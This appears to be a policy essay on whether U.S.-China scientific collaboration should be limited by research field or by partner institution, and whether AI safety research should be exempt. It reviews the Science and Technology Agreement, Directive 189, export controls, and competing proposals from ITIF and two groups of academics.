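# Limiting U.S.-China Scientific Collaboration by Research Field, and Whether AI Safety Should Be Exempt

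## How the United States and China do research together, and which rules apply

Joint research between the United States and China ranges from papers co-written by two professors to projects that government agencies run together for decades. The two governments formalized it in 1979, when China lagged far behind in science and Washington wanted a counterweight to the Soviet Union. China is now a scientific peer and a strategic rival, and American analysts and officials disagree over which joint research should continue. Some would decide by subject, allowing work on endangered species, for example, but not on electric vehicles. Others would bar work with particular Chinese institutions on any topic, and still others would leave all unclassified research open. A narrower dispute is whether research on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe and secure should stay open even where other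 AI research is closed.

### Who works together, and who decides

Most joint work happens outside government, between scientists at universities and laboratories, and usually results in a co-written paper. No U.S. official has to approve these papers. The scientists choose their own collaborators, within limits set by their universities, the terms of their grants and export law. The United States co-writes more papers with China than with Germany, Japan or the United Kingdom, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, an essay by Deborah Seligsohn and Scott Kennedy for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that Chinese co-authors overtook British ones in 2015. The number of joint papers has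 dropped since 2018.

Government agencies run their own projects with Chinese counterparts, and officials decide at every step. An agency such as the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration proposes the work, the State Department reviews it, and a wider group of agencies led by the White House reviews it again before it can start. State Department officials described this procedure in the Voice of America report *US, China sign 5-year amended agreement on science and technology cooperation*. The Congressional Research Service counted about 30 agency-level protocols and 40 sub-agreements, on subjects from crop science to nuclear fusion. A decades-long study in this programme helped to prevent millions of birth defects, and joint surveillance of influenza has improved the seasonal vaccine. Cohen and Simon (2024) also cite joint climate studies, which included work on carbon capture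 and gathered atmospheric data that helped to explain air quality in American cities.

Some projects have had a joint centre, such as the U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center, which the U.S. Department of Energy and China's Ministry of Science and Technology created in 2009 as a ten-year effort. More than 1,000 people from American universities, national laboratories and companies took part. Officials on both sides praised it, but some American firms objected that its focus on bringing new technologies to market ignored the risk of sharing basic U.S. inventions and helped Chinese competitors in fields including electric vehicles. When the work depends on one country's laboratory, the host can end it alone. In 2019, China cut off access to U.S.-funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

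Students and visiting researchers move mostly from China to the United States. In 2023 American universities had about 124,000 Chinese graduate students, a quarter of all their foreign graduate students, while a reported 469 Americans were studying in China. Universities choose whom to admit or host, the State Department grants or refuses the visa, and the Department of Homeland Security controls how long the holder may stay. Until 2026 students could stay for as long as their degree took. That year Homeland Security issued a rule, with a start date of September 15, that limits each stay to four years unless the student obtains an extension. Many American science doctorates take longer. A coalition of education groups and unions sued in August to overturn the rule, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* (2026).

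### The Science and Technology Agreement

The government projects operate under the Science and Technology Agreement, which President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed on January 31, 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. The agreement did not need the Senate's consent. It sets terms for the projects that agencies choose to carry out but does not require any particular project. Results become public unless the two sides agree otherwise. A joint commission, under the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and China's science ministry, is supposed to meet every year. Cooperation is to be based on "equality, reciprocity, and mutual benefit". Reciprocity means that each side gives and receives comparable access, data or knowledge, and much of the later dispute is over whether China has done so.

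The agreement's first term was five years, and the governments renewed it roughly every five years after that, though not always on time. It lapsed on October 26, 2017. At the end of January 2018, the two sides revived it with a six-month extension, which they backdated to the day after the lapse (State Department, *Scientific and Technological Cooperation*, 2018). They fully renewed the agreement later that year. The Congressional Research Service dates the renewal to June 27, while others date it to August or September.

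The 2018 renewal brought new terms on intellectual property, which the two countries had disputed for years. The agreement called for inventions to be shared equitably, but a Chinese regulation on technology imports gave the Chinese side any improvements made in China. Mark Cohen, a specialist in Chinese intellectual property, traces this conflict in China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025). The United States challenged the regulation at the World Trade Organization in March 2018, and China revised it a year later. Meanwhile, American patent officials had identified more than 400 Chinese patents linked to projects under the agreement that China had commercialised with no commercial benefit to the United States.

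In June 2023, Representative Elise Stefanik and other Republicans in Congress urged the Secretary of State not to renew the agreement. They cited Department of Agriculture projects on dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, such as software that analyses drone images to manage irrigation. The Biden administration extended the agreement for six months in August 2023 and for another six in February 2024. The agreement lapsed on August 27, 2024.

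On December 13, 2024, the two governments signed a protocol in Beijing that amends the agreement and extends it for five years. The new term began on August 27, 2024, so the agreement runs until August 2029 and on paper there was no gap. Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024) reports the same start date from China's science ministry. McKenzie's *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (2024) reports that Representative John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the signing an attempt to constrain the next administration. Seligsohn welcomed it. She doubted that the Trump administration would have renewed the agreement, and told The Philadelphia Inquirer, in *U.S. and China renew science and tech pact*, that some of the new safeguards looked like an effort to make it last.

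The protocol covers basic research between the two governments. The State Department's examples were tsunami warnings, influenza data, air quality monitoring and pest management, and a department official added earthquake sensor data. Earlier versions also encouraged work between universities, and work in the social sciences and humanities. The effect of this narrowing is unclear. The U.S. government had always held that the agreement governed only its own work, while the Chinese government had read it as support for scientific cooperation in general. The CSIS essay does not settle whether universities will notice any difference.

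Several terms are new. Each government is to use its "best efforts" to let the other's scientists and equipment enter and leave promptly, and neither should arbitrarily detain the scientists or forbid them to leave the country. An annex on data transparency and reciprocity gives agencies a way to exchange government data. It was added in response to China's Data Security Law of 2021, which made Chinese data harder to work with. It is still unclear what protects an American researcher who takes Chinese data abroad. A breach of the terms triggers a dispute procedure, which the Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* describes as binding, and a termination clause allows proposed projects to be cancelled for bad faith.

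The State Department also said that the agreement "does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies". These are fields that the White House lists as important to national security. They include AI and quantum computing, as the Associated Press noted in *US updates a science and technology pact with China* (ABC News). The exclusion keeps those fields out of government projects under the agreement, but it does not stop two university laboratories from working on them together.

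The State Department announced the protocol without releasing the text, which it published in April 2025. Cohen was somewhat disappointed by it. He wrote in China IPR that it gives private partners no protection and drops the idea of exchanging information on patents that come out of joint projects. He also found what he considers a mistranslation. The English text says "regulations", but the Chinese uses a word for a lower-ranking kind of rule, which could indirectly bring back the old ownership terms. He still thought a "narrow and weak bridge" was better than none. Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called in Senate testimony for restricting the agreement (Atkinson, 2026).

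### Directive 189 and open research

University scientists work mainly under an older policy, National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Ronald Reagan's administration issued on September 21, 1985. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), as the directive is titled, covers fundamental research, which it defines as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production, because companies and governments ordinarily keep those results to themselves.

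The government was then worried about the Soviet bloc. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, had studied the leakage of American technology. It concluded that a good deal had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open publication had contributed only a minor part. The directive follows from that finding. Before a federal agency awards a research grant or contract, it must decide whether the work needs to be classified, or formally kept secret. If it does, the usual secrecy procedures apply to the results. If it does not, the agency may not restrict how the researchers conduct or report the work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". The directive has no category for research that is unclassified but sensitive.

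The Defense Department later reaffirmed the policy for the fundamental research it funds, in a memorandum that the university association AAU posted as *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. The policy's weak point is its exception for statutes, since Congress can write a restriction into law at any time. The Wolf Amendment of 2011, which bars scientists from using NASA money for bilateral work with China, is one such restriction. A proposed budget-office rule would in effect extend it to every federal agency, according to *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), a summary of Washington Post reporting by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The policy drew suspicion from the start. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described academics'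 relief at the new policy and then a loophole in it.

### Export controls, entity lists and the technologies list

Export controls are laws that require a licence to send certain goods, software and technical knowledge abroad. The Commerce Department controls dual-use items and the State Department controls weapons. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Under these laws, an engineer who explains a controlled technology to a Chinese student in an Ohio laboratory has exported it to China. Results of fundamental research are exempt if the scientists intend to publish them. *The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research* (2001), a COGR handout for research administrators, shows that universities trace this exemption to Directive 189. The exemption covers knowledge but not equipment, so a team that is free to publish everything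 it finds may still need a licence to ship an instrument to its partner in Beijing.

A restricted entity is an organisation on a U.S. government list that limits dealings with it. The best-known list is the Commerce Department's Entity List. Anyone sending a listed organisation goods or technology that Commerce controls needs a licence, often even for items that could otherwise go to China without one, and for many entries Commerce presumes it will refuse. A listing does not in itself forbid an American to write a paper with someone at the listed university, as long as they exchange only publishable research. The Defense Department keeps a separate list for research security, the effort to stop others from taking or misusing research in ways that harm national or economic security. In 2026 it added some of China's most prominent universities, according to *Pentagon list threatens US science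 edge* (2026) in China Daily, another state newspaper. Research funders can turn such lists into outright bans. *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the National Science Foundation plans to do so for its grantees in fiscal 2027.

The critical and emerging technologies list, by contrast, prohibits nothing. Experts from 18 federal departments, agencies and White House offices drew up the February 2024 version, the National Science and Technology Council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024). It names 18 fields, from hypersonics to biotechnologies, with more than 100 subfields. Agencies may consult it when they design their own measures, but the council warned against reading it as a ranking of priorities for policy or funding. Its effect depends on how others use it. The law firm Arnold & Porter,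 in *White House Releases Updated Critical and Emerging Technologies List* (2024), told companies to expect it to guide export controls and the screening of foreign investment, and the State Department used the same category to define the limits of the 2024 protocol.

The boundary between excluded and permitted work is unclear. The 2024 list includes geophysical and environmental sensing, but the State Department's own examples of permitted work include earthquake sensor data and air quality monitoring. These are consistent only if officials distinguish between developing a sensor and sharing its readings. The list also includes batteries, electric engines, carbon management, and technologies for improving "AI safety, trust, security, and responsible use", which puts the development of AI safety tools in the same excluded category as the rest of AI.

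In August 2026 the White House replaced the list with a shorter one, in an appendix to its *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026). The 2024 list covered technologies "potentially significant" to national security, while the new one covers those that are or may become "critically important". It has 14 fields, which are listed in Smith's *OSTP Issues National Security Science, Tech Strategy* (2026). AI is still included, now grouped with autonomy. The heading for clean energy generation and storage, which included batteries and electric engines, has been removed, and nuclear energy is the only energy field with its own heading.

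### By field or by partner

A limit by field, such as the protocol's exclusion of critical and emerging technologies, allows or bars joint research according to its subject. To apply one, an official has to judge what a project is about and what its results could be used for. A limit by partner bars work with named institutions or countries whatever the subject, as the Wolf Amendment does for NASA funds. Applying it takes less scientific judgement, but someone has to keep the list current and find out who a researcher's real employers and funders are. Export controls combine the two, since whether a licence is needed can depend on the item or the recipient.

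The same project can pass a test based on research field and fail one based on the partner institution. A study of panda habitats with a university on a restricted list would be harmless by field but still forbidden because of the partner. A battery project with an unlisted university might be restricted because of its field. Under Directive 189, both projects would be unrestricted unless the funding agency had classified the work or a statute restricted it.

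## The case for closing fields that feed strategic industries

Robert Atkinson and ITIF would permit or end most joint research with China based on its subject. They want American scientists to keep working with China on subjects such as endangered species, and to stop wherever the work could strengthen Chinese companies in industries that ITIF considers strategic. The position grew out of a larger project on industrial competition, ITIF's *National Economic Power Industry Series*, which published 19 reports between November 2025 and November 2026 with support from the Smith Richardson Foundation. ITIF's *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2*, from March 2026, contains the proposals on research. In *Measuring What Matters*, Atkinson (2026) presented most of them to a Senate subcommittee on July 21 and went further on some.

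### Which industries carry national power

ITIF defines national power as a country's ability to keep other countries from acting against its core interests and to impose its will on them. Most of that power used to come from military strength, but ITIF argues that in an integrated world economy a country also gains power by making things that its rivals cannot do without. ITIF's *Assessing the Clout of US National Power Industries vs China* (2026) contrasts China's near monopoly on Christmas tree tinsel, which gives it no leverage, with its strength in the active ingredients of medicines, which matters because Americans need the drugs.

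In ITIF's November 2025 overview report, *Marshaling National Power Industries to Preserve America's Strength*, Atkinson argues that the United States needs to be stronger than China and that national power depends heavily on certain industries. He also argues that China is trying to overtake the United States in those industries, that it can, and that its gains there come at American expense. He accepts that if any one of these claims were false, existing economic policy would be good enough.

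ITIF calls strategic industries "national power industries", meaning advanced traded industries that it considers critical to economic strength and national security. ITIF's *US National Power Industries Are at Risk* (2025) identifies them by sorting all 970 industries in the standard North American classification into four categories. The sorting relies heavily on the Commerce Control List, the Commerce Department's list of dual-use items whose export can require a licence.

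| Category | How an industry qualifies | Examples | Share of industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Pentagon contracts supplied over half its receipts in fiscal 2022 | Missiles, military vehicles, fighter jets | 0.5% |
| Dual-use | It makes an item on the Control List and faces international trade | Semiconductors, aircraft, chemicals, sensors, biotechnology research | 13.4% |
| Enabling | It makes a Control List item but faces no international trade, or it makes other intermediate or capital goods | Cars, construction equipment, satellite telecommunications | 8.4% |
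| Nonstrategic | All remaining industries | Furniture, toys, wind turbines, law firms | 77.7% |

The defense, dual-use and enabling categories together contain 216 industries, which employed 9.5 percent of American workers in 2022.

ITIF also moved some industries by judgement, probably including cars. Its sorting rules would class a traded consumer product that is not on the Control List as nonstrategic, but ITIF counts car-making as an enabling industry because it employs 47,000 engineers and buys from more than 5,600 specialised suppliers, whose machining and casting skills military manufacturers also need. ITIF seems to have moved wind turbines in the other direction. Utilities buy them as capital goods, which would make the industry enabling, but ITIF leaves it out, reasoning that a Chinese cut-off would only make electricity slightly more expensive for a few years. Atkinson's standard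 example of research that should stop is electric vehicles, and that example seems to depend more on a judgement about the car industry than on the sorting rules.

### Why ITIF counts a Chinese gain as an American loss

The first advanced chip, drug dose or airliner costs far more to make than each one after it. A company's average cost therefore falls as it sells more, and the profits from one generation of products pay for the research behind the next. Atkinson concludes that a sale lost to a Chinese competitor takes money from the American firm's next product and adds it to the competitor's. He told the Senate that if Western countries limited their purchases from the Chinese aircraft maker COMAC, Boeing would have more to reinvest and COMAC would advance more slowly.

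A company that is losing sales may cut its research, bring out a worse product, lose more sales and cut again. Once it closes, its engineers and suppliers disperse, and anyone who wants to re-enter the industry has to rebuild everything against a larger rival. ITIF says Chinese firms came to dominate solar panels, shipbuilding, high-speed rail and telecommunications equipment in this way. Atkinson worries much less about losing an industry to an ally. He said that if South Korea took over semiconductors, it would be bad for America but not the end of the world.

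The American record is more mixed than this account suggests. Between 2007 and 2022, manufacturing employment fell by 19 percent in enabling industries and 17 percent in dual-use ones, while total U.S. employment rose by 11 percent. But ITIF also found that dual-use employment outside manufacturing almost doubled, largely because software publishing grew by 167 percent. Atkinson also concedes that some Chinese advances benefit everyone. He writes that a Chinese cure for Alzheimer's disease would help the whole world, although it would weaken the American drug industry.

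All of this concerns sales rather than joint research. To connect the two, ITIF has to show that knowledge from American laboratories ends up in Chinese products, and its evidence for this is fairly thin. It quotes a 2014 report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The report concluded that the U.S. government had treated scientific cooperation mainly as diplomacy, while the Chinese government used it to build scientific capabilities. ITIF adds that projects under the Science and Technology Agreement have dealt with electric vehicles, agricultural and human biotechnology, nanotechnology and technical standards. It does not estimate what Chinese companies gained from any of these projects, or what the American side got back.

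ITIF does not expect limits to stop China either. It thinks Western countries could have greatly reduced the damage by acting 20 years ago, but that the most they can do now is stop actively helping and slow the spread of Chinese firms in world markets.

### Why universities will not hold back alone

ITIF expects that universities will not drop the risky partnerships on their own, and it uses the prisoner's dilemma from game theory to explain why. In the dilemma, police question two suspects separately. If only one confesses and implicates the other, he goes free and the other serves the full sentence. If both confess, each serves half the sentence, and if neither does, both get the minimum. Each suspect shortens his own sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. So both confess, and both serve longer than if they had stayed silent.

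In ITIF's version of the prisoner's dilemma, confessing corresponds to dealing with China. An American university that turns down a Chinese company's offer to fund a battery laboratory loses the money, and another university probably accepts, so China gets the research anyway. ITIF says the same incentive affects cities that buy the cheapest electric buses, federal agencies that save money on Chinese goods, and allied governments that make their own trade deals with Beijing. It concludes that American institutions will hold back together only if laws, regulations or incentives make them.

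The comparison fits universities imperfectly. Both suspects would be better off if both kept silent, so each would welcome a rule that bound them both. Universities might not welcome a rule that stopped all of them from working with China, because they would lose students, money and colleagues, while the benefit, if ITIF is right, would go mostly to American manufacturers and the country as a whole. ITIF itself gives reasons for this doubt, writing that universities see science as a global good, depend on Chinese tuition and guard their autonomy against the federal government. The problem is therefore more like pollution, where a factory's owners profit and other people bear the harm. Legislation could deal with either kind of problem, but if this one is like pollution, officials should expect universities to resist.

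The dilemma also exists between countries. If American universities stop collaborating with China and European ones continue, China may lose little. ITIF raises the same concern about exports, arguing that the Commerce Department should block a sale only when it is certain that China cannot get similar technology at home or from another country. It cites the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, whose share of the world equipment market rose from 29 percent in early 2018 to 31 percent by 2024 despite American controls, while American suppliers lost more than $33 billion in sales. ITIF also argues that Chinese students would go to universities in other countries if America turned them away.

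It does not apply the same condition to joint research. One possible justification is that the United States gives up less by stopping joint research than by stopping exports, because an export earns money for an American firm and a co-written paper does not. That holds only if the Chinese partner was contributing little. Atkinson partly addresses the problem of substitution by proposing to admit allied countries to new joint research programmes with the United States if they limited the flow of knowledge to China in similar ways and paid an appropriate share of the cost.

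### The test for joint research, and what follows from it

Atkinson would allow joint research to continue where it is reciprocal and does not help China advance in technologies that support its national power industries. He told the Senate, "Endangered species research sharing, yes. EV research sharing, no." A project has to meet both conditions. An even exchange of battery data would fail because it helps one of those industries, and a wildlife study would fail if China kept all the data. The conditions apply regardless of which country is ahead, so electric-vehicle research fails even though Atkinson ranks China level with or ahead of the United States in that industry.

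In July 2026, ITIF used the same test to oppose the proposed Office of Management and Budget (OMB) rule that would extend the Wolf Amendment's ban to every federal agency, with exceptions only by statute or agency approval. In its *Comments to OMB Regarding Its Proposed Rule to Revise the Guidance* (2026), ITIF asked that limits apply only to national power industries, and that cooperation still be allowed within those industries when both countries benefit, as in AI safety and security. Atkinson left out that exception when he restated the test to the Senate eight days later.

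For government projects, ITIF would keep the Science and Technology Agreement but limit it to areas that give China no help with technologies related to national power industries. Most of ITIF's other proposals concern universities, which the agreement does not govern.

Universities would have to disclose all research partnerships with Chinese researchers or companies in real time. Section 117 of the Higher Education Act already requires them to report foreign gifts and contracts above $250,000, but ITIF considers enforcement weak. It cites a 2024 report from the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party about $17 million that Georgia Tech received from an entity affiliated with Tianjin University, and nearly $22 million that the University of California, Berkeley, received from entities affiliated with Tsinghua University. Investigators discovered these contracts years after they began.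 Real-time disclosure would also cover partnerships where no money changes hands, which current law does not.

In March, ITIF also proposed that researchers get permission from the National Science Foundation before working with Chinese military institutions or their affiliates, including the "seven sons of national defense", a group of universities that focus on military research. In July, Atkinson proposed extending the requirement to dual-use research with any Chinese university.

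ITIF would also deny federal research funding to universities that take research money from China, and it would have universities recruit postdocs from the United States, allied countries or countries such as India before turning to China. It wants tighter screening of Chinese science students, but not a ban. It cites a study which found that 87 of 100 Chinese AI researchers who were studying in the United States in 2019 were still there in 2025, but also a 2024 survey in which only 43 percent of Chinese students intended to stay.

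ITIF would limit collaboration both by field and by partner. Its proposed ban on Chinese funding would apply to every subject, so an American university could run a joint panda study but could not accept Chinese money for it. ITIF also supports the SAFE Research Act, a bill that would deny federal grants to scientists with certain ties to China.

### The complaint about the Entity List

Atkinson welcomed the National Science Foundation's plan to bar its grantees from working with blacklisted Chinese organisations, but thought it was a decade late and too narrow. He told the Senate that the Entity List includes universities affiliated with the Chinese military but not Tsinghua and Peking universities, two of the country's most prestigious.

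Atkinson attributes the gap to how the Commerce Department adds names to its list. Officials must have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that an organisation took part in an activity of concern. Those facts might involve a particular purchase, a laboratory's role in a weapons programme or a breach of export rules. A university that trains many of China's chip designers but has no such incident on record stays off the list. He calls the system "transaction-evidentiary, not capability-based" and considers it a holdover from a time when Washington worried more about weapons than industrial competition.

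If the aim is to slow Chinese industry, he is right that the Entity List is a poor tool. But its requirement for evidence also protects against arbitrary decisions, since officials must point to something an organisation did. A standard based on capability would have no obvious limit, because every good engineering university has skills that industry can use. The Defense Department's separate list, which now includes some of China's most prominent universities, may also cover some of what the Entity List misses.

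Atkinson proposes that the National Science Foundation require approval for joint work with any Chinese university if the research relates to dual-use technologies. The rule would cover Tsinghua and Peking without adding them to any list. Under Directive 189, only a statute can restrict unclassified fundamental research, so this would be a considerable change, and the foundation might need Congress to act first. Atkinson does not specify whether the requirement would extend to projects the foundation does not fund.

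Read literally, the approval rule would also fail to cover his own example, a joint electric-vehicle project with Tsinghua, because ITIF classifies car-making as an enabling industry, not a dual-use one. The rule would cover the project if it concerned a part such as a motor or a chip, both of which ITIF counts as dual-use.

### What an amendment would add to the 2024 protocol

Atkinson told the Senate that the Biden administration's changes to the Science and Technology Agreement had "nothing to do with preventing transfer of key knowledge to China". ITIF had made the same claim in March. The claim is hard to reconcile with the 2024 protocol, which excluded critical and emerging technologies, plainly to prevent such transfers.

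Atkinson names no project that has passed such knowledge to China under the new terms, and the projects he objects to are ones he says the agreement supported "over the years". He could still be right that the exclusion achieves little, but a more defensible claim would be that the new terms do not go far enough.

ITIF's amendment would go further in some respects. The protocol excludes the development of certain technologies but may still allow basic research in the same fields. ITIF would rule out "any assistance", and it believes that other countries capture most of the benefit of American basic research, so it would presumably exclude that research too. The amendment would also add older industries, such as cars and construction equipment, that ITIF considers strategic because they support other industries.

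The effect of ITIF's amendment on electric-vehicle research depends on which White House list applies. The 2024 list included batteries and electric engines, so the exclusion already covered much of the research that Atkinson wants to stop. The 2026 list dropped that heading. If officials interpret the protocol by the 2026 list, electric-vehicle projects may have become eligible again, and ITIF's amendment would exclude them. ITIF would be more permissive on wind power, since it considers wind turbines nonstrategic, while the 2024 list had a heading for clean energy generation.

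An amendment would not directly affect most joint research, which takes place outside the agreement. Even for government projects, Washington may not need an amendment, which would require China's consent. American officials already review each proposal and could apply ITIF's test now by rejecting projects that fail it.

### How far the list of industries stretches

Deciding which projects to disqualify is harder, because ITIF's list classifies businesses by what they make, and research projects have no industry codes. The Congressional Research Service names the areas in which agencies have made agreements with China, and several of them relate to industries on ITIF's list. Biomedical research supports pharmaceuticals and biotechnology, remote sensing uses satellites and sensors, work on measurement bears on measuring instruments, and transportation includes cars and aircraft. If "any assistance"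 to a related technology is enough to disqualify a project, much of the existing programme could end.

Influenza is a good test because supporters of the agreement often cite it. Joint surveillance has improved the seasonal vaccine, but vaccines are a product of the pharmaceutical industry, which ITIF counts as dual-use. Atkinson does not say whether this work would be allowed. Instead, he remarks that it cannot have worked well because COVID came from China. COVID is a different disease, however, so the pandemic does not show that the influenza work failed.

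National power industries make up 22 percent of American industries, but they probably account for a much larger share of the uses of science, because many of the others are businesses such as barber shops and law firms, for which scientists do little research. Basic research is especially hard to assign to an industry in advance. ITIF's *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 5* (2026) describes the resulting knowledge as crossing industry boundaries "unpredictably". ITIF makes that point to argue for more spending on applied research, but it also means that officials will often be unable to tell which basic projects would help a Chinese power industry.

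ITIF faced a similar difficulty in classifying industries and drew a firm line. Perfume makers employ chemists whose discoveries may spread to the rest of the chemical industry, but ITIF classifies perfume as nonstrategic because "arguing that everything is strategic means that nothing is strategic". It could treat research the same way and bar only projects whose immediate purpose is to improve a listed industry's products. That rule would bar a battery project but allow an air-quality study, which uses sensors without improving them. Influenza surveillance would still be in doubt, because vaccine makers use the results directly.

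## The case for grading fields by risk and benefit

Two groups of American scholars have proposed sorting research by field in ways that would keep most joint work with China going. Unlike Atkinson, both groups consider what the United States would lose by ending that work. In *Finding Safe Zones for Science* (Issues in Science and Technology, autumn 2021), Valerie Karplus, Granger Morgan and David Victor sort fields by how much the two countries could gain from working together and how much political trouble the work might cause. In *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* (2026), Wagner and Simon propose "smart openness", which grades fields green, yellow or red, mainly by security risk.

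### Joint gains and political fallout

Karplus, Morgan and Victor thought scientists could no longer defend collaboration just by saying that it brings large gains, because such claims carry little political weight when two governments mistrust each other. They wanted scientists to choose projects that could survive a crisis, such as a major hack or a military escalation in the South China Sea, and drew a grid with two axes to guide the choice.

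The horizontal axis shows how much more the two societies are expected to gain by working together than separately. Mature technologies and innovations close to the market, such as wind power and aerospace, rank low. Fundamental research ranks higher, especially where neither country is clearly ahead or the projects are complex and expensive. No company or country can easily keep the results of such research to itself, so both sides benefit from pooling ideas.

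The vertical axis shows the risk that joint work would itself start or worsen a political dispute. Fields rank higher on it when their results have uses in defense or in industries where the two countries compete. They rank lower when powerful groups in both countries want the work to continue, or when hardly anyone outside the field cares about it.

Joint work is most likely to last in fields with high gains and low risk. The paper's examples include basic biology, genomics, radio astronomy, the study of neutrinos and gravitational waves, and costly demonstrations of useful technologies, such as those at the U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center. The paper credits the center with publications, patents and goodwill, and says a larger and more dependable program would probably have achieved much more. The center is an odd example of low risk, though, because some American firms complained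 that it helped Chinese competitors in electric vehicles.

A joint study of the origins of COVID-19 would offer high gains at high risk. Missile guidance and quantum encryption combine high risk with low gains, and the authors have the lowest expectations for such fields. They also discuss Huawei's telecommunications equipment here, but admit that without classified evidence they cannot tell how much American objections reflect real security concerns and how much they protect Huawei's competitors. Wind power offers low gains at low risk. Collaboration would provoke little dispute, but the technology is now too mature for joint research to add much.

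Fields can move around the grid as the science advances. Discoveries in solid earth physics, which the authors consider safe, could help engineers design missile guidance systems, and progress in basic quantum physics could quickly change what is possible in encryption. Carbon capture could mature as wind power did, leaving the two countries less to gain from working together. Politics can also move a field. By 2021, Americans were already wary of even fundamental joint research on lithium batteries, because China and Korea dominated the industry.

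Sometimes scientists can lower the risk by changing the project. The authors suggest that the two countries could set up a program to control future diseases that spread from animals to people, rather than investigate where COVID-19 came from.

In *Scientific Cooperation with China*, a reply published in Issues in Science and Technology, the dean of Tsinghua University's Schwarzman College welcomed the framework but doubted that fields would fit neatly into it. Karplus and her co-authors had treated technical standards as a safe field, which the dean questioned for some industries. The dean also argued that tracing the origin of COVID-19 became risky only because people politicized the pandemic.

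The COVID objection points to a weakness in the vertical axis, which measures political reaction. A field can come to count as unsafe without any change in the science or in what China could do with it. Measuring political reaction is reasonable for picking projects that will last, but it is a poor guide to what the government should restrict, because politicians could make a harmless field risky by attacking it and then cite the risk as a reason to end the work.

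In January 2025, Karplus, Morgan and Victor updated their examples in a *Nature* commentary written with three senior Chinese scientists. According to UC San Diego's *Being Tough on China is Bad for Science*, they now named polar science and cosmology as safe zones and expected more blowback from research on machine intelligence or pharmacology. They also urged federal and philanthropic funders to offer dependable money for joint work, arguing that scientists cannot rely on agencies that both fund such work and punish people for it.

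The framework differs most from Atkinson's approach on its horizontal axis. Karplus, Morgan and Victor add up the gains to both countries without considering how they are divided, so a project could rank high even if China received most of the benefit. Atkinson treats a Chinese gain in a strategic industry as an American loss. Karplus, Morgan and Victor acknowledge that Chinese firms, with state support, might bring joint discoveries to market faster than American firms, but reply that this could happen even if each country did its research alone. That reply holds only if joint research does little to speed up Chinese firms, an effect neither side estimates.

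They make a stronger case when they warn against defining dual-use technology too broadly. For years, the United States banned exports of the stronger encryption that financial companies needed. European suppliers developed and sold it instead, using published knowledge or their own discoveries, so the ban didn't keep the technology from anyone, and American companies lost much of the market.

### Political engineering

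For fields with high gains and high risk, the authors recommend what they call "political engineering", which means designing a project to benefit a powerful domestic group whose support will sustain it when foreign relations are bad.

Their precedent is research on carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide before it reaches the atmosphere and stores it. The U.S. Department of Energy funded this work for more than 15 years at local universities and companies from West Virginia to New Mexico. American and Chinese researchers ran integrated projects when relations between their countries were good, and switched to separate but coordinated projects when relations worsened. The joint program survived the tensions of the first Trump administration, but the governments did not renew it after 2020. The authors expected the research groups in both countries to continue with domestic support and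 to be ready to resume joint work later.

The precedent supports only part of their argument, because local benefits seem to have protected the American research but not the joint program. A university in West Virginia has good reason to lobby for its own carbon capture grant, but much less reason to lobby for a Chinese partner. Political engineering would probably work better if the American group needed something only the Chinese side could provide, such as a test site or a large set of patients. The more useful lesson may be that researchers can fall back on separate but coordinated projects, which let them stay in contact without defending a fully joint program.

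### Three kinds of risk and three colors

Caroline Wagner and Denis Simon worry instead that scientists do not know what is allowed. Wagner is an emeritus professor at Ohio State University who has worked for Congress and the State Department. Simon studies Chinese innovation and helped run Duke Kunshan University, in China. They wrote their brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favors military restraint.

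Wagner and Simon complained in a March 2026 *Science* editorial, quoted in the brief, that researchers "are often left to guess" and that a wrong guess can have severe consequences. The government has set disclosure rules and penalties but has not told scientists which collaborations are safe. Research is either classified and closed, or unclassified and open in theory but subject to unpredictable political scrutiny. Wagner and Simon want to add a middle category with known rules.

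They begin with three dimensions of risk that they take from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the U.S. government:

- The nature of the risk is the kind of harm that could result, such as a transfer of military capability, economic loss, a smaller technological lead or a compromise of intelligence.
- Its likelihood is how probable the harm is. A field that foreign agents actively target, or whose results they have diverted before, is more worrying than one with only a theoretical weakness.
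- Its consequences are how severe the harm would be. An irreversible strategic shift is worse than a small improvement in a rival's abilities.

A field is green if it rates low on all three dimensions, and yellow if at least one is elevated. It is red if two or more are high, or if the consequences would be catastrophic, however unlikely. Green research would be fully open, as under Directive 189, and red research would be classified or limited to Americans.

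Wagner and Simon compiled a table of 70 fields and subfields with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The table lists 28 green entries, 22 yellow and 13 red, plus seven "boundary fields" that they provisionally placed in red. They call the scheme a working hypothesis and invite other experts to change it.

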